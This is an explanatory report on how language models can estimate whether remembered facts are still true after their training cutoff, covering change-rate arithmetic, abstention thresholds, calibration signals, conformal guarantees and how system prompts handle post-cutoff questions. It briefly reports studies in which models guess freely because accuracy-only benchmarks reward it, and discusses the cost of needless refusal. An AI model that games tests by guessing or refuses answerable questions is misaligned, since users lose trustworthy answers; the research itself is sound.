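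Whether people set the answer is a better guide than the wording. The boiling point of water is a physical fact, so it will stay the same. But committees can revise the limit for lead in blood, and drug doses, tax thresholds, building codes and default software settings can change too. A source's name can indicate how often it is revised. One of the cancer cases depends on "Version 5.2024" of an American guideline on thyroid cancer, and a document that reaches a fifth version within a year changes often, even if most revisions leave any particular recommendation unchanged.

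### The arithmetic for a prime minister

A model can estimate how often a country changes its prime minister by dividing the number of past changes in its training text by the number of years they cover. Eight changes in 32 years would give a rate of 0.25 changes per year, or one every four years on average.

Now assume that a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance of one in any given month is then about 0.25/12, or 2.1%, and the chance of no change is 97.9%. For the prime minister to survive the eighteen months from June 2026 to December 2027, this has to happen eighteen times in a row, and 0.979 multiplied by itself eighteen times is about 0.68. With smaller and smaller slices of time, the result approaches

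exp(−hg)

where h is the rate of change per year, g is the gap in years, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) to the power x. With h = 0.25 and g = 1.5, this is exp(−0.375), or 0.69.

The model must also have remembered the right name in the first place. If there is a 95% chance of that, the chance that its answer is correct in December 2027 is 0.95 × 0.69, or 0.65.

Neither factor can replace the other. For example, a question can have a permanent answer that the model never learned. When Pletenev and colleagues used only their classifier's score to separate a small Llama model's right answers from its wrong ones, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 on six question sets, which is about chance.

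The formula slightly underestimates the chance of being right, because an answer can change and then change back. Vu and colleagues give the example of the Emmy for best drama series. *Succession* won it in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could have given the correct answer by luck. Former prime ministers also sometimes return to office, but too rarely to matter much here.

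The table shows exp(−hg) for other rates and gaps, before any allowance for faulty memory.

| Average time between changes | h | Gap of 0.5 years | Gap of 1.5 years | Gap of 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

FreshQA's slow-changing class could reasonably include all of the first three rows. After a year and a half, an answer in that class might have an 86% chance of still being correct or only a 47% chance, so the label alone doesn't help much in estimating whether the answer has changed. The fast-changing label is enough to conclude that an answer has probably changed, because even one that changes only once a year has just a 22% chance of still being correct after that time.

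A model that doesn't know the date can average over the possible gaps since training. If it considers gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years equally likely, the average chance that the answer hasn't changed is (0.88 + 0.69 + 0.54)/3, or 0.70. Multiplying by 0.95 for memory gives 0.67. This is slightly higher than the 0.65 for a known gap of 1.5 years because the shorter gap raises the chance by more than the longer gap lowers it.

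Uncertainty about the date therefore makes very little difference, provided the model's guesses are centred on the right gap. But a model that assumes no time has passed will have 95% confidence in an answer that has a 65% chance of being right.

### When the rate isn't constant

A constant rate means that a prime minister who took office last week is as likely to leave next month as one who has been there for nine years. That assumption is tolerable when a model has no other information, but models usually have some.

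Suppose a prime minister has a 45% chance of losing office at each election, held every four years, and otherwise leaves at a rate of 0.1 per year. Her chance of lasting a full four years is 0.37, the same as with a constant rate of 0.25 per year. But if there was an election in March 2027, the chance that she is still in office in December is 0.86 × 0.55, or 0.47. If no election fell in the gap, it is 0.86. The constant rate gives 0.69 in both cases, too high with the election and too low without it. A model can avoid both errors by using a low rate for ordinary months and multiplying by the chance that she survives each scheduled vote.

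**Fixed terms.** A US president who began a final four-year term in January 2025 will very probably still be in office in December 2027, since only death, resignation or removal could end the term early. Assuming one change every four years, the formula gives a probability of only 0.69. It still gives 0.51 for February 2029, even though the term will certainly be over by then.

Annual prizes are similar. The jury of the German board game award Spiel des Jahres picks a winner every summer. If a model's training text ends in June 2026 and someone asks in September for the latest winner, the constant rate implies a 78% chance that the old answer is still right, but that answer is almost certainly wrong. Zhang and Choi's method doesn't handle regular intervals either, and they suggest adding this in future work.

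The chance of dying within a year is well under 1% for a typical 50-year-old in a rich country and roughly 15% for a 90-year-old. After a year and a half, a 50-year-old former prime minister is almost certainly still alive, while a 90-year-old one has a little under an 80% chance of being alive. A model that applies the same death rate to both will underestimate the 50-year-old's chance of being alive and overestimate the 90-year-old's. When someone dies, the answers to many other questions about them also stop changing. The number of books Stephen King has written can keep rising while he is alive, but it will change little after his death, apart from posthumous publications.

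A model should adjust its estimate for news that already pointed to a change. If the prime minister said in May 2026 that she would step down in the autumn, how often the country changes prime ministers on average is nearly irrelevant. The model should give her name a very low chance of still being right, and it may even know who was likely to take over. A pending court case, a serious illness or a takeover bid can also make a change more likely for a while.

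Piryani and colleagues call questions like these non-stationary, because how fast their answers change depends on circumstances. In their example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. They put 1,121 of their 4,031 questions in this group. These questions are difficult for a model because the relevant reports tend to come from the last few months before its cutoff, the period it knows least about.

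The rate at which an answer changes can also fall to zero. Zhang and Choi's system predicted that the number of episodes of the television series *Touching Evil* would change within about a year, although the show had ended long before.

### Treating single events as forecasts

Some questions are about events that were unresolved when the model's training ended, so the model has no earlier answer that might still be correct. If a user asks in December 2027 whether two companies completed their merger or whether a ceasefire held, a model with a June 2026 cutoff has to estimate how likely that outcome was, much as a person in June 2026 would forecast events a year and a half ahead.

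AI systems have become good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A lead of 0.26 points therefore corresponds to probabilities about 0.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, or about 22%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually in summer 2026.

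The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on a different test. The superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, arguing that an AI system that starts from market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome. *Not So Fast* also cites Metaculus professionals beating AI "by a large margin", but they didn't do so in either of the 2026 seasons that Wilson reports.

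But these results provide little evidence about how well a model forecasts from memory. The Metaculus bots typically search the news before they forecast, so they can use information up to that day. A model without search that answers in December 2027 has no information about the last year and a half of polls, resignations and court rulings.

In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) measured how access to news affects models' accuracy. They gave six models questions about events that had already been resolved, leaving out any question whose forecasting period began before the model's cutoff. Working from memory, the models were right 58.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68.8% when they could search articles from before a simulated forecast date, set halfway through the forecasting period. It was 74.7% with articles up to a day before the outcome, and 88.8% with the live web,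 where a model could sometimes find the answer itself. Reasoning through chains of causes from memory didn't help, and accuracy was 56.6%.

The same experiment shows how easily a model can seem to predict events it actually remembers. GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the full set of questions correctly from memory, but only 52.7% after the researchers removed those it might have read about in training.

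But search doesn't always help. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast the outcomes of 150 prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They compared each model's squared error with that of the market price. Search improved every model's overall score but made seven of the ten worse on politics. GPT-5.2's error on politics was almost the same as the market's without search, but 48% larger with it.

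That is encouraging for a model without search, but the evidence is thin. There were only 30 political markets, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error. All the markets closed between October 2025 and January 2026, within about three months of the latest training cutoff among the models. Even very accurate forecasts over three months are poor evidence of how well a model would forecast over eighteen. Also, 73% of all the outcomes were "no", so a model could do fairly well by expecting most proposed events not to happen.

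A model with a June 2026 cutoff has to forecast the March 2027 election nine months ahead, without any news from the campaign. The rate at which governments in that country lose elections is probably a better guide than any detailed story the model could construct about the campaign. If its training data shows that the government was already unpopular, the model should adjust its estimate for that.

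## Deciding whether to answer: calibration and selective prediction

In December 2027, the model estimates a 65% chance that the most recent prime minister in its training data is still in office. Whether it should give her name depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns 0. If q is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

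q − k(1 − q)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when q is greater than k/(1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (k = 1), the threshold is 0.50. Giving the name scores 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 points on average, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points (k = 3), the threshold is 0.75. Giving the name now scores 0.65 − 1.05 = −0.40 points on average, so the model should abstain. Answering and abstaining have the same average score when k is about 1.9.

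The right value of k depends on the user, since a wrong name may do much more harm in an official letter than in a crossword. The right decision also changes as the model ages. Under the same assumptions as before (95% reliable memory and a new prime minister every four years on average), the chance of being right falls below 0.75 about eleven months after the cutoff, and below 0.50 after about two years and seven months.

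### Chow's rule, coverage and risk

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the threshold rule to C. K. Chow, who derived it in 1957 for pattern recognition and returned to it in 1970. Chow's version assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty, c, to declining to answer. The best policy is to answer when the chance of being right is greater than 1 − c, which is the rule above with c = 1/(1 + k).

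*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that deciding whether to answer doesn't require an exact probability. If c is 0.2, the system only has to determine whether its chance of being right is above 0.8, so estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. At k = 3, a model that puts the prime minister's chance at 0.50 instead of 0.65 still makes the right decision.

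Many operators would struggle to choose a value for k. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a later approach, which Pietraszek introduced in 2005. The operator instead sets a limit on selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, and the system answers as many questions as it can within that limit. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to find a suitable threshold for a classifier that is already trained, given some measure of its uncertainty.

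A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. For example, users might ask a model 100 questions eighteen months after its cutoff, in five groups of 20. The model's memory is 95% reliable for every group. The answers in the first group never change, while those in the other four change every ten, four, two and one years on average. The model's chances of being right are then 0.95, 0.82, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.21. Each row of the table adds one more group, starting with the safest.

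| Lowest chance the system accepts | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Points at k = 1 | Points at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 19.0 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.82 | 40% | 35.4 | 4.6 | 11.5% | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| 0.65 | 60% | 48.4 | 11.6 | 19.3% | 36.8 | 13.6 |
| 0.45 | 80% | 57.4 | 22.6 | 28.3% | 34.8 | −10.4 |
| 0.21 | 100% | 61.6 | 38.4 | 38.4% | 23.2 | −53.6 |

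The best coverage is 60% at k = 1 and 40% at k = 3, as the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75 imply. At 60% coverage, about 81% of the answers are right, which is above 75%, but adding the third group, which includes the prime minister question, still lowers the score by 8 points at k = 3. The easy questions raise the average, so an operator who checks only overall accuracy would miss the answers that weren't worth giving.

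### Where confidence scores come from

The table assumes that the system has a good probability for every question. In practice, developers have several imperfect signals to choose from.

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, but this partly reflects how common the answer is in the training text. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) gives an example in which a model confidently chose a wrong answer that was more popular than the right one. When the researchers took popularity into account, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 across six models and three datasets. This kind of error is a particular risk when a prime minister took office just before the training cutoff, because the training text probably mentions the predecessor more often.

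A model can also decide whether to answer by checking whether its repeated answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. The share answered correctly also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5.

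Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. This is easy, but the results are often poor. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging the age of an author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence also differed a lot between models, so the number mostly reflected which model had answered.

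Post-training seems to make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways and found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than the same kind of model before that training. Larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), small models with about four billion parameters could match frontier models on calibration, while the stated confidence of some large models didn't reflect how well they did.

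### A separate model to check the answers

A developer can instead train a second model to score the first one's answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training the answering model itself, using rewards like those in the threshold rule, to say "I don't know". The experiments used Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba.

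To build the checker, which they call a selector, the researchers had the model write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. They trained an adapted copy of the model to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right, then used another 500 questions to convert the copy's scores into probabilities. The system released an answer only if its estimated probability of being right was above the threshold.

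Using the original model to assess answers needed fewer resources. The researchers gave the model a question and an answer, compared the probabilities it assigned to the words "True" and "False", and calibrated the result on the same 500 questions.

The table shows averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on 2,000 new questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The risk column pools all the answers given. With a threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned 0. This is the earlier scoring divided by 1 + k, so it leads to the same decisions.

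| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of four trained answering models | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Original model's calibrated judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

When the selector decided which questions to answer, the system answered more of them and made fewer errors than when the original model decided for itself. Training the selector three times took under two hours, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took almost 24. The results of those runs varied too much with the random seed to show whether training the answering model works. Stating a threshold in the prompt gave the worst results, and the model would have scored higher by never answering.

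### Directions inside the model

A model's hidden states offer another signal, and developers can also change them. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the hidden states that makes a model abstain. They built pairs of questions that differ in one place, such as who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. They averaged the hidden states for each kind of question over 64 pairs and called the difference between the two averages an abstention direction.

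When they added this direction to the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a small model, the model abstained more often, and when they subtracted it, the model abstained less often. The effects were strongest in the middle layers. They also computed directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, the other two causes of abstention in the framework of Wen and colleagues. Adding or subtracting one direction also affected abstention for the other causes, so the three directions seem to share a component.

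This would make it an imprecise way to prevent outdated answers. Adding a direction also raised over-abstention, so a developer who used it to stop the model naming former prime ministers would probably stop it answering some questions it should answer. The direction for missing knowledge also comes from invented names like *Starlight Reverie*, while a prime minister who appears in thousands of articles is much more like *Pride and Prejudice*.

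### Confident in an answer that has changed

All of these signals mainly measure how well the model learned a fact, and it may have learned the prime minister's name perfectly. Suppose its confidence is 0.95, which reflects only its memory, but its chance of being right in December 2027 is 0.65. At k = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the model answers. Its confidence implies an expected score of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 points, but its actual expected score is 0.65 − 1.05 = −0.40.

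Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. The model would abstain only if the threshold were at least 0.95 (k ≥ 19), and it would then also decline to answer equally well-learned questions whose answers never change.

A threshold that worked in testing can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose a developer tests a system at its training cutoff on 1,000 questions about who holds various offices. The system has 95% confidence in 600 answers and 60% in the other 400, and both figures are accurate. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers only the 600 and gets 570 right, so its selective risk is 5%.

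Eighteen months later, users ask the same 1,000 questions. The weights haven't changed, so the system gives the same 600 answers with the same confidence. If each office changes hands every four years on average, about 390 of the 570 names that were correct (69%) are still correct. Coverage is still 60%, so an operator who monitors only how often the system abstains would not notice that selective risk has risen from 5% to about 35%.

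Experiments by Elbadry and colleagues confirm that these signals help little with outdated answers. The table gives the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) across six models for detecting facts that had changed since the cutoff.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's first word or word piece | 0.52 |
| Disagreement in meaning among repeated answers | 0.54 |
| Hidden-state probe for whether a statement is true | 0.55 |
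| Hidden-state probe for uncertainty | 0.56 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on changed facts | 0.87 |

This comparison shows that developers can't use the first four methods as they are to find outdated answers, though it isn't a fair contest with the last method because the first four were designed for a different job. In one test, the researchers flagged the fifth of answers with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. This missed 55% of the outdated answers that named a former office-holder. Almost a third of those answers had lower entropy, and so higher model confidence, than the typical correct answer.

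A calculation based on how often an office changes hands did better than any of the confidence signals, and it required no access to the model's internals. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe trained on changed facts. On the 8% of questions about facts with no earlier change, the calculation was no better than chance, but the probe had an AUROC of 0.78.

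The probe also seems to use different information from the confidence signals. When Elbadry and colleagues removed the directions for correctness and uncertainty from the hidden states and retrained the probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. When they trained it on 17 kinds of facts and tested it on an eighteenth, its AUROC still averaged 0.82. However, the largest model tested had only nine billion parameters, and the method requires access to the model's hidden states.

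Zhang and Choi multiplied confidence by the chance that the answer hasn't changed. This can correct confidence that is too high on average, but it did little to improve the ranking of answers, which a selective system uses to decide which questions to decline. If every score falls by the same factor, the system answers fewer questions but is no better at choosing them.

Research on confidence often leaves out this problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

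### Thresholds on unfamiliar questions

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studies a related problem, in which users' questions differ from those in training. The researchers trained a model to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on questions drawn half from the same dataset and half from another source, such as news articles or trivia. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar half. When it answered only if the probability it gave its answer was high enough, it could answer 48% of the questions while getting 80% of those answers right.

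The researchers then trained a calibrator, a small program that predicted whether an answer was right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Some of its training examples came from a second unfamiliar dataset, different from the one in the test. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% of the questions at the same accuracy. It could have answered 75% if it had ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

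Examples of one kind of unfamiliar question therefore helped with another kind. A similar approach may work for changes over time. Nobody can collect questions about events that haven't happened yet, but a developer can take an older model, collect facts that changed after its cutoff, and train a calibrator on the model's mistakes about them.

Terven and colleagues tested their TriviaQA selector, without adjustment, on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. At a threshold of 0.85, 89% of its answers were right on TriviaQA and 66% on NQ-Open. At 0.65, the figures were 84% and 54%. On NQ-Open, the selector scored below a system that always abstains.

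Some of that drop comes from strict automatic grading, which accepted only answers that matched a list. After a reviewer corrected a sample of the grades, the selector's score on NQ-Open was close to zero, the score for always abstaining. The researchers found no clear benefit from answering over abstaining, even though the selector ranked NQ-Open answers better than the original model did.

In both studies, the questions themselves differed from those used in training, which a system could in principle detect. But the question "Who is the prime minister?" has the same wording in December 2027 as in June 2026, and only the answer may have changed, so a detector for unusual questions would not flag it.

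### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. For example, it can keep the chance of giving a user a wrong answer at or below 5%, even if the model's confidence scores are poor.

Suppose a developer has 999 questions with known answers and lowers the threshold as far as possible while the model answers at most 49 of them wrongly. Adding one to both numbers, to allow for a wrong answer to the next question, gives 50/1,000, or 5%. If the next question is effectively another random draw from the same pool, the chance that the model answers it wrongly is at most 5%.

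Mathematicians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new question in among the other 999 would not change the probabilities. Terven and colleagues point out that the guarantee is also limited because it covers all questions, not just the ones the system answers. If a system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

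Exchangeability fails here because the developer checked the 999 answers against the world of June 2026, and the user is asking about December 2027. An answer can be wrong in December 2027 only if it was already wrong in June 2026 or the correct answer has changed since. If each correct answer has a 31% chance of having changed, as with the prime minister, the limit on wrong answers rises from 5% to 36%. The 31% is only an estimate, so the 36% limit isn't guaranteed.

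If the user's questions are otherwise like the 999, the original guarantee still means there is at most a 5% chance that the system gives a name that was wrong in June 2026. An answer dated June 2026 is wrong only if the name was wrong then, so the 5% limit applies to it however much time has passed.

Another option is to choose a new threshold every month, using questions with up-to-date answers. This restores the guarantee for questions from about that month. But if the confidence scores are about the same for current and outdated answers, the system can get back to 5% only by declining most questions.

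Chow's rule doesn't depend on exchangeability, so it still gives the best decision in December 2027 if it is given the true chance of being right. The estimate used in place of that true chance fails.

### Do tests reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models answer too readily because of how developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In the threshold rule, k and the threshold are then both 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so over a long test, guesses like this will raise its score.

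The researchers looked at ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The 2026 article illustrates the effect with results from SimpleQA, where OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but answered more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. A developer who compares the models by accuracy alone would choose o4-mini.

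They propose telling the model the scoring rule in each question. The instructions state a confidence target t and say that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is k in the rule above. Targets of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9, though the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the middle one. A well-behaved model would then answer whenever its chance of being right was above the target, and guess freely when the target was zero.

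The 2026 article tests this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary scoring, checking for consistent answers lowered all four models' accuracy, which would give a developer competing on accuracy a reason not to use the check. When the researchers told the models how they would be scored, a version of the same check improved every model's score at every penalty. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

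Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. Someone asking who the prime minister is won't add that a wrong answer loses three points. Even a model that follows stated targets perfectly needs a sensible default for questions that come without one, and the scoring proposal doesn't supply it.

Others have doubted whether a single model can follow many different targets. An earlier attempt to train one failed because its error rates hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) succeeded by changing how the training used the rewards. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. So one model can respond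 to different targets, although this one's accuracy was still well short of the highest target, 90%.

A bigger problem for post-cutoff events is that the proposal targets guessing, and an outdated answer usually isn't a guess. In the mathematical model of Kalai and colleagues, each possible answer is either valid or an error, and this doesn't change between training and testing. But the prime minister's name may be valid in June 2026 and an error in December 2027. If a language model is 95% confident in the old name, a stated confidence target of 0.75 or even 0.90 won't stop it from answering. Penalties would discourage such answers only if the questions included facts that had changed since the cutoff, so that a model lost points for giving the old answer.

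## Choosing the wording: refusal, dated answer, conditional answer or probability

When the model's chance of being right is below the threshold, it shouldn't state the name without qualification. But it can make one of several weaker statements that are more likely to be true.

Suppose the model knows that the country in the example had an election due in March 2027. In June 2026 the prime minister was Anna Berg and the opposition leader was Jonas Lind (both invented). With the rates used earlier, Berg has a 47% chance of still being in office in December 2027, or about 45% after allowing for a 5% chance that the model remembers the wrong name. If Lind takes over whenever the government loses, and then leaves office at a rate of 0.1 per year, his chance is 0.95 × 0.45 × exp(−0.1 × 0.75), or about 40%, where 0.45 is the chance that the government loses. That leaves about 15% for everyone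 else.

The table gives six ways to reply when a user asks who the prime minister is.

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Dated answer | "In June 2026 it was Anna Berg." |
| Conditional answer | "If the government won the March 2027 election, it's probably still Anna Berg. If it lost, it's probably Jonas Lind." |
| Probability | "There's about a 45% chance that it's Anna Berg and a 40% chance that it's Jonas Lind." |
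| Position in time only | "My training data ends in June 2026, and it's now December 2027." |
| Search first | "Jonas Lind. He took office in April 2027, according to the government's website." |

A user who gets the flat refusal learns nothing about the country and can't tell why the model refused. The model may never have learned the name, or the company running the service may have banned political questions. The user will probably look the name up elsewhere, which is fine, but may also stop asking the model political questions it could answer well. A refusal is best when anything the model could add would be useless or harmful.

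The dated answer is 95% likely to be true however late the question comes, and it gives the user a name to search for. But the user may skip over the date, and the date itself may be too late, since the model could easily have missed a resignation in May 2026. "The latest reports I have, from spring 2026, name Anna Berg" is safer. The dated answer also leaves out the election, which the model knows about and the user may have forgotten. The model can fix this by adding "but there was an election due in March 2027, so check whether she's still in office". For questions about who holds an office, this longer version is probably the best default when the model can't search.

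The conditional answer names the right person in about 85% of cases, compared with 45% for Berg's name alone. A user who remembers hearing that the government lost gets the answer immediately, but one who doesn't know who won must look up the election result, and could just as easily have looked up the prime minister.

Probabilities let users apply their own thresholds. A 45% chance may be good enough for a pub quiz but not for an official letter. But the number looks more precise than it is. Lowering the government's chance of losing the election from 45% to 35% raises Berg's chance of still being in office from 45% to 53%, and nobody could estimate the risk of an election loss to within ten points nine months ahead. Probabilities are best for users who ask for odds or have to plan for several outcomes.

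Stating only when the training data ends is truthful, but it leaves the user to find the answer. The model could also have given a name, an election date and a likely successor. This form is more useful when the model has no other relevant information. If a user asks whether there was an explosion in the capital last night, "My training data ends in June 2026, so I can't know" is about as much as the model can truthfully say.

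Searching first is the best option when it works. However, a model may fail to search when it should. It may also find a page from February 2027 that names Berg and present it as current, so search results need dates too. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025), OpenAI's advice to developers using that model, includes a sample prompt that requires the model to browse for questions about office-holders and, for news, to compare the date of each page with the date of the event.

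### The case for refusing and the case against

Refusal makes most sense when the stakes are high and the facts change quickly. Suppose a user with a wildfire near their house asks whether the authorities have ordered their street to evacuate. Evacuation orders can change within hours, and a wrong "no" could be fatal. "There was no order in June 2026" would be true but useless, and it might reassure someone who should be preparing to leave.

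The model should therefore leave out what it remembers. But it can still tell the user that it can't see current orders, that the local emergency service can, and that the user should leave if they feel unsafe. This is two sentences longer than a flat refusal and much more useful.

OpenAI gives similar guidance in an example about a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. A user asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen. In the approved reply, the model explains that it can't read the label and asks for the name of the medication.

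A stronger argument for refusal is that some readers will ignore the date in a dated answer. Suppose a reader gains 1 point from a right name and loses 3 from a wrong one (k = 3). A reader who takes Berg to be the current prime minister then loses 1.20 points on average (0.45 − 3 × 0.55 = −1.20). Suppose also that a reader who notices the date gains 0.30 points, because an old name is still somewhat useful. If 20% of readers ignore the date, the gains and losses cancel out, and if more do, refusing is better.

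The 0.30 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that the choice depends heavily on the stakes and on how quickly the answer changes. If there has been no election since the cutoff, Berg's chance is 65%, and the dated answer is better than refusing as long as fewer than 43% of readers ignore the date. If there has been an election and the penalty is nine points, that limit drops to about 6%.

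The strongest argument against refusal is that it withholds a lot of useful knowledge. If a user asks for the leaders of 100 countries, and each changes every four years on average, about 65 of the model's names will still be right after eighteen months. About 95 will be right for June 2026. A model that refuses all questions about office-holders gives the user none of these names. Some users also don't need the current name. Someone reading an article from early 2026 wants to know who was in office then, and the model can tell them.

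When facts such as prices, releases or policies may have changed, Singh and Okcular advise developers to have models without tools answer in general terms and mention that details may have changed. This works well for a price, since "a few hundred dollars" can stay true after the exact figure changes. But it doesn't work when a user asks who the prime minister is, because a general answer, such as that the prime minister usually leads the largest party in parliament, probably tells the user nothing new.

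### When a conditional answer helps

A conditional answer is most useful when there are few possible outcomes and the user would do something different in each. Suppose a user asks in December 2027 whether they need a visa for a trip in January. The model's training text includes an agreement, signed in May 2026, that would end the visa requirement once both countries' parliaments had approved the agreement. The model can reply, "If both parliaments have approved the agreement, you don't need a visa. If they haven't, apply at least four weeks before you travel."

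By contrast, the answer "If nothing has changed, it's Anna Berg; if something has, it's someone else" follows a pattern that is true of any office on any day. The first half is a dated answer without the date, and the second half adds no information.

Too many possible outcomes also make a conditional answer unhelpful. Three separate yes-or-no events have eight combinations of outcomes, and few users will read all eight. If ten people are about equally likely to have succeeded Berg, listing them won't help much either. In either case, the model should give the dated answer and mention the event or events that could have changed it.

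A conditional answer can also make the outcomes sound equally likely. If the government was 30 points behind in the polls in June 2026, the model should add that the government looked likely to lose.

When the user should do the same thing whatever has happened, the model can leave out the conditions. For example, if someone wants to write to the prime minister after an election but doesn't know who that is, the best advice may be to address the letter to "The Prime Minister", which is correct whoever won.

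### What developers tell their models

Anthropic has changed the instructions in its published prompts over about two years. The table summarizes each prompt's instructions for when the model has no search tool.

| Model | Cutoff in the prompt | Question about a current office-holder | Claim about an event after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | Answer as an informed person in August 2023 would | No separate instruction |
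| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | April 2024 | Answer as an informed person in April 2024 would | Discuss it without confirming or denying it |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | Answer as an informed person in October 2024 would | Say that the model can't know either way |
| Claude Opus 4 | January 2025 | Give the latest information and say that things may have changed | Neither agree nor deny |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | The same, and point to web search | Neither agree nor deny, because the model can't check |
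| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | The same, and point to web search | Neither confirm nor deny without search |

For Claude Opus 3, Anthropic relied almost entirely on the comparison with an informed person from August 2023. The May 2026 version of the prompt kept this wording, although August 2023 was by then almost three years in the past. Anthropic also asked the model to warn users that it might "hallucinate", or make things up, but only when a question concerned facts likely to appear once or twice on the internet. A prime minister's name appears thousands of times, so this warning would not cover it. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic extended the warning to very recent events.

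The rule against confirming or denying later events is older than Fable 5.1. Anthropic used it in a prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model with an April 2024 cutoff. Anthropic went further in that prompt by forbidding the model to call such events rumours or "unverified", and also told it not to speculate about current events, especially ongoing elections. Taken literally, the ban on speculation would rule out giving a probability for Berg, and perhaps the conditional answer too. The Sonnet 3.7 prompt doesn't include this restriction.

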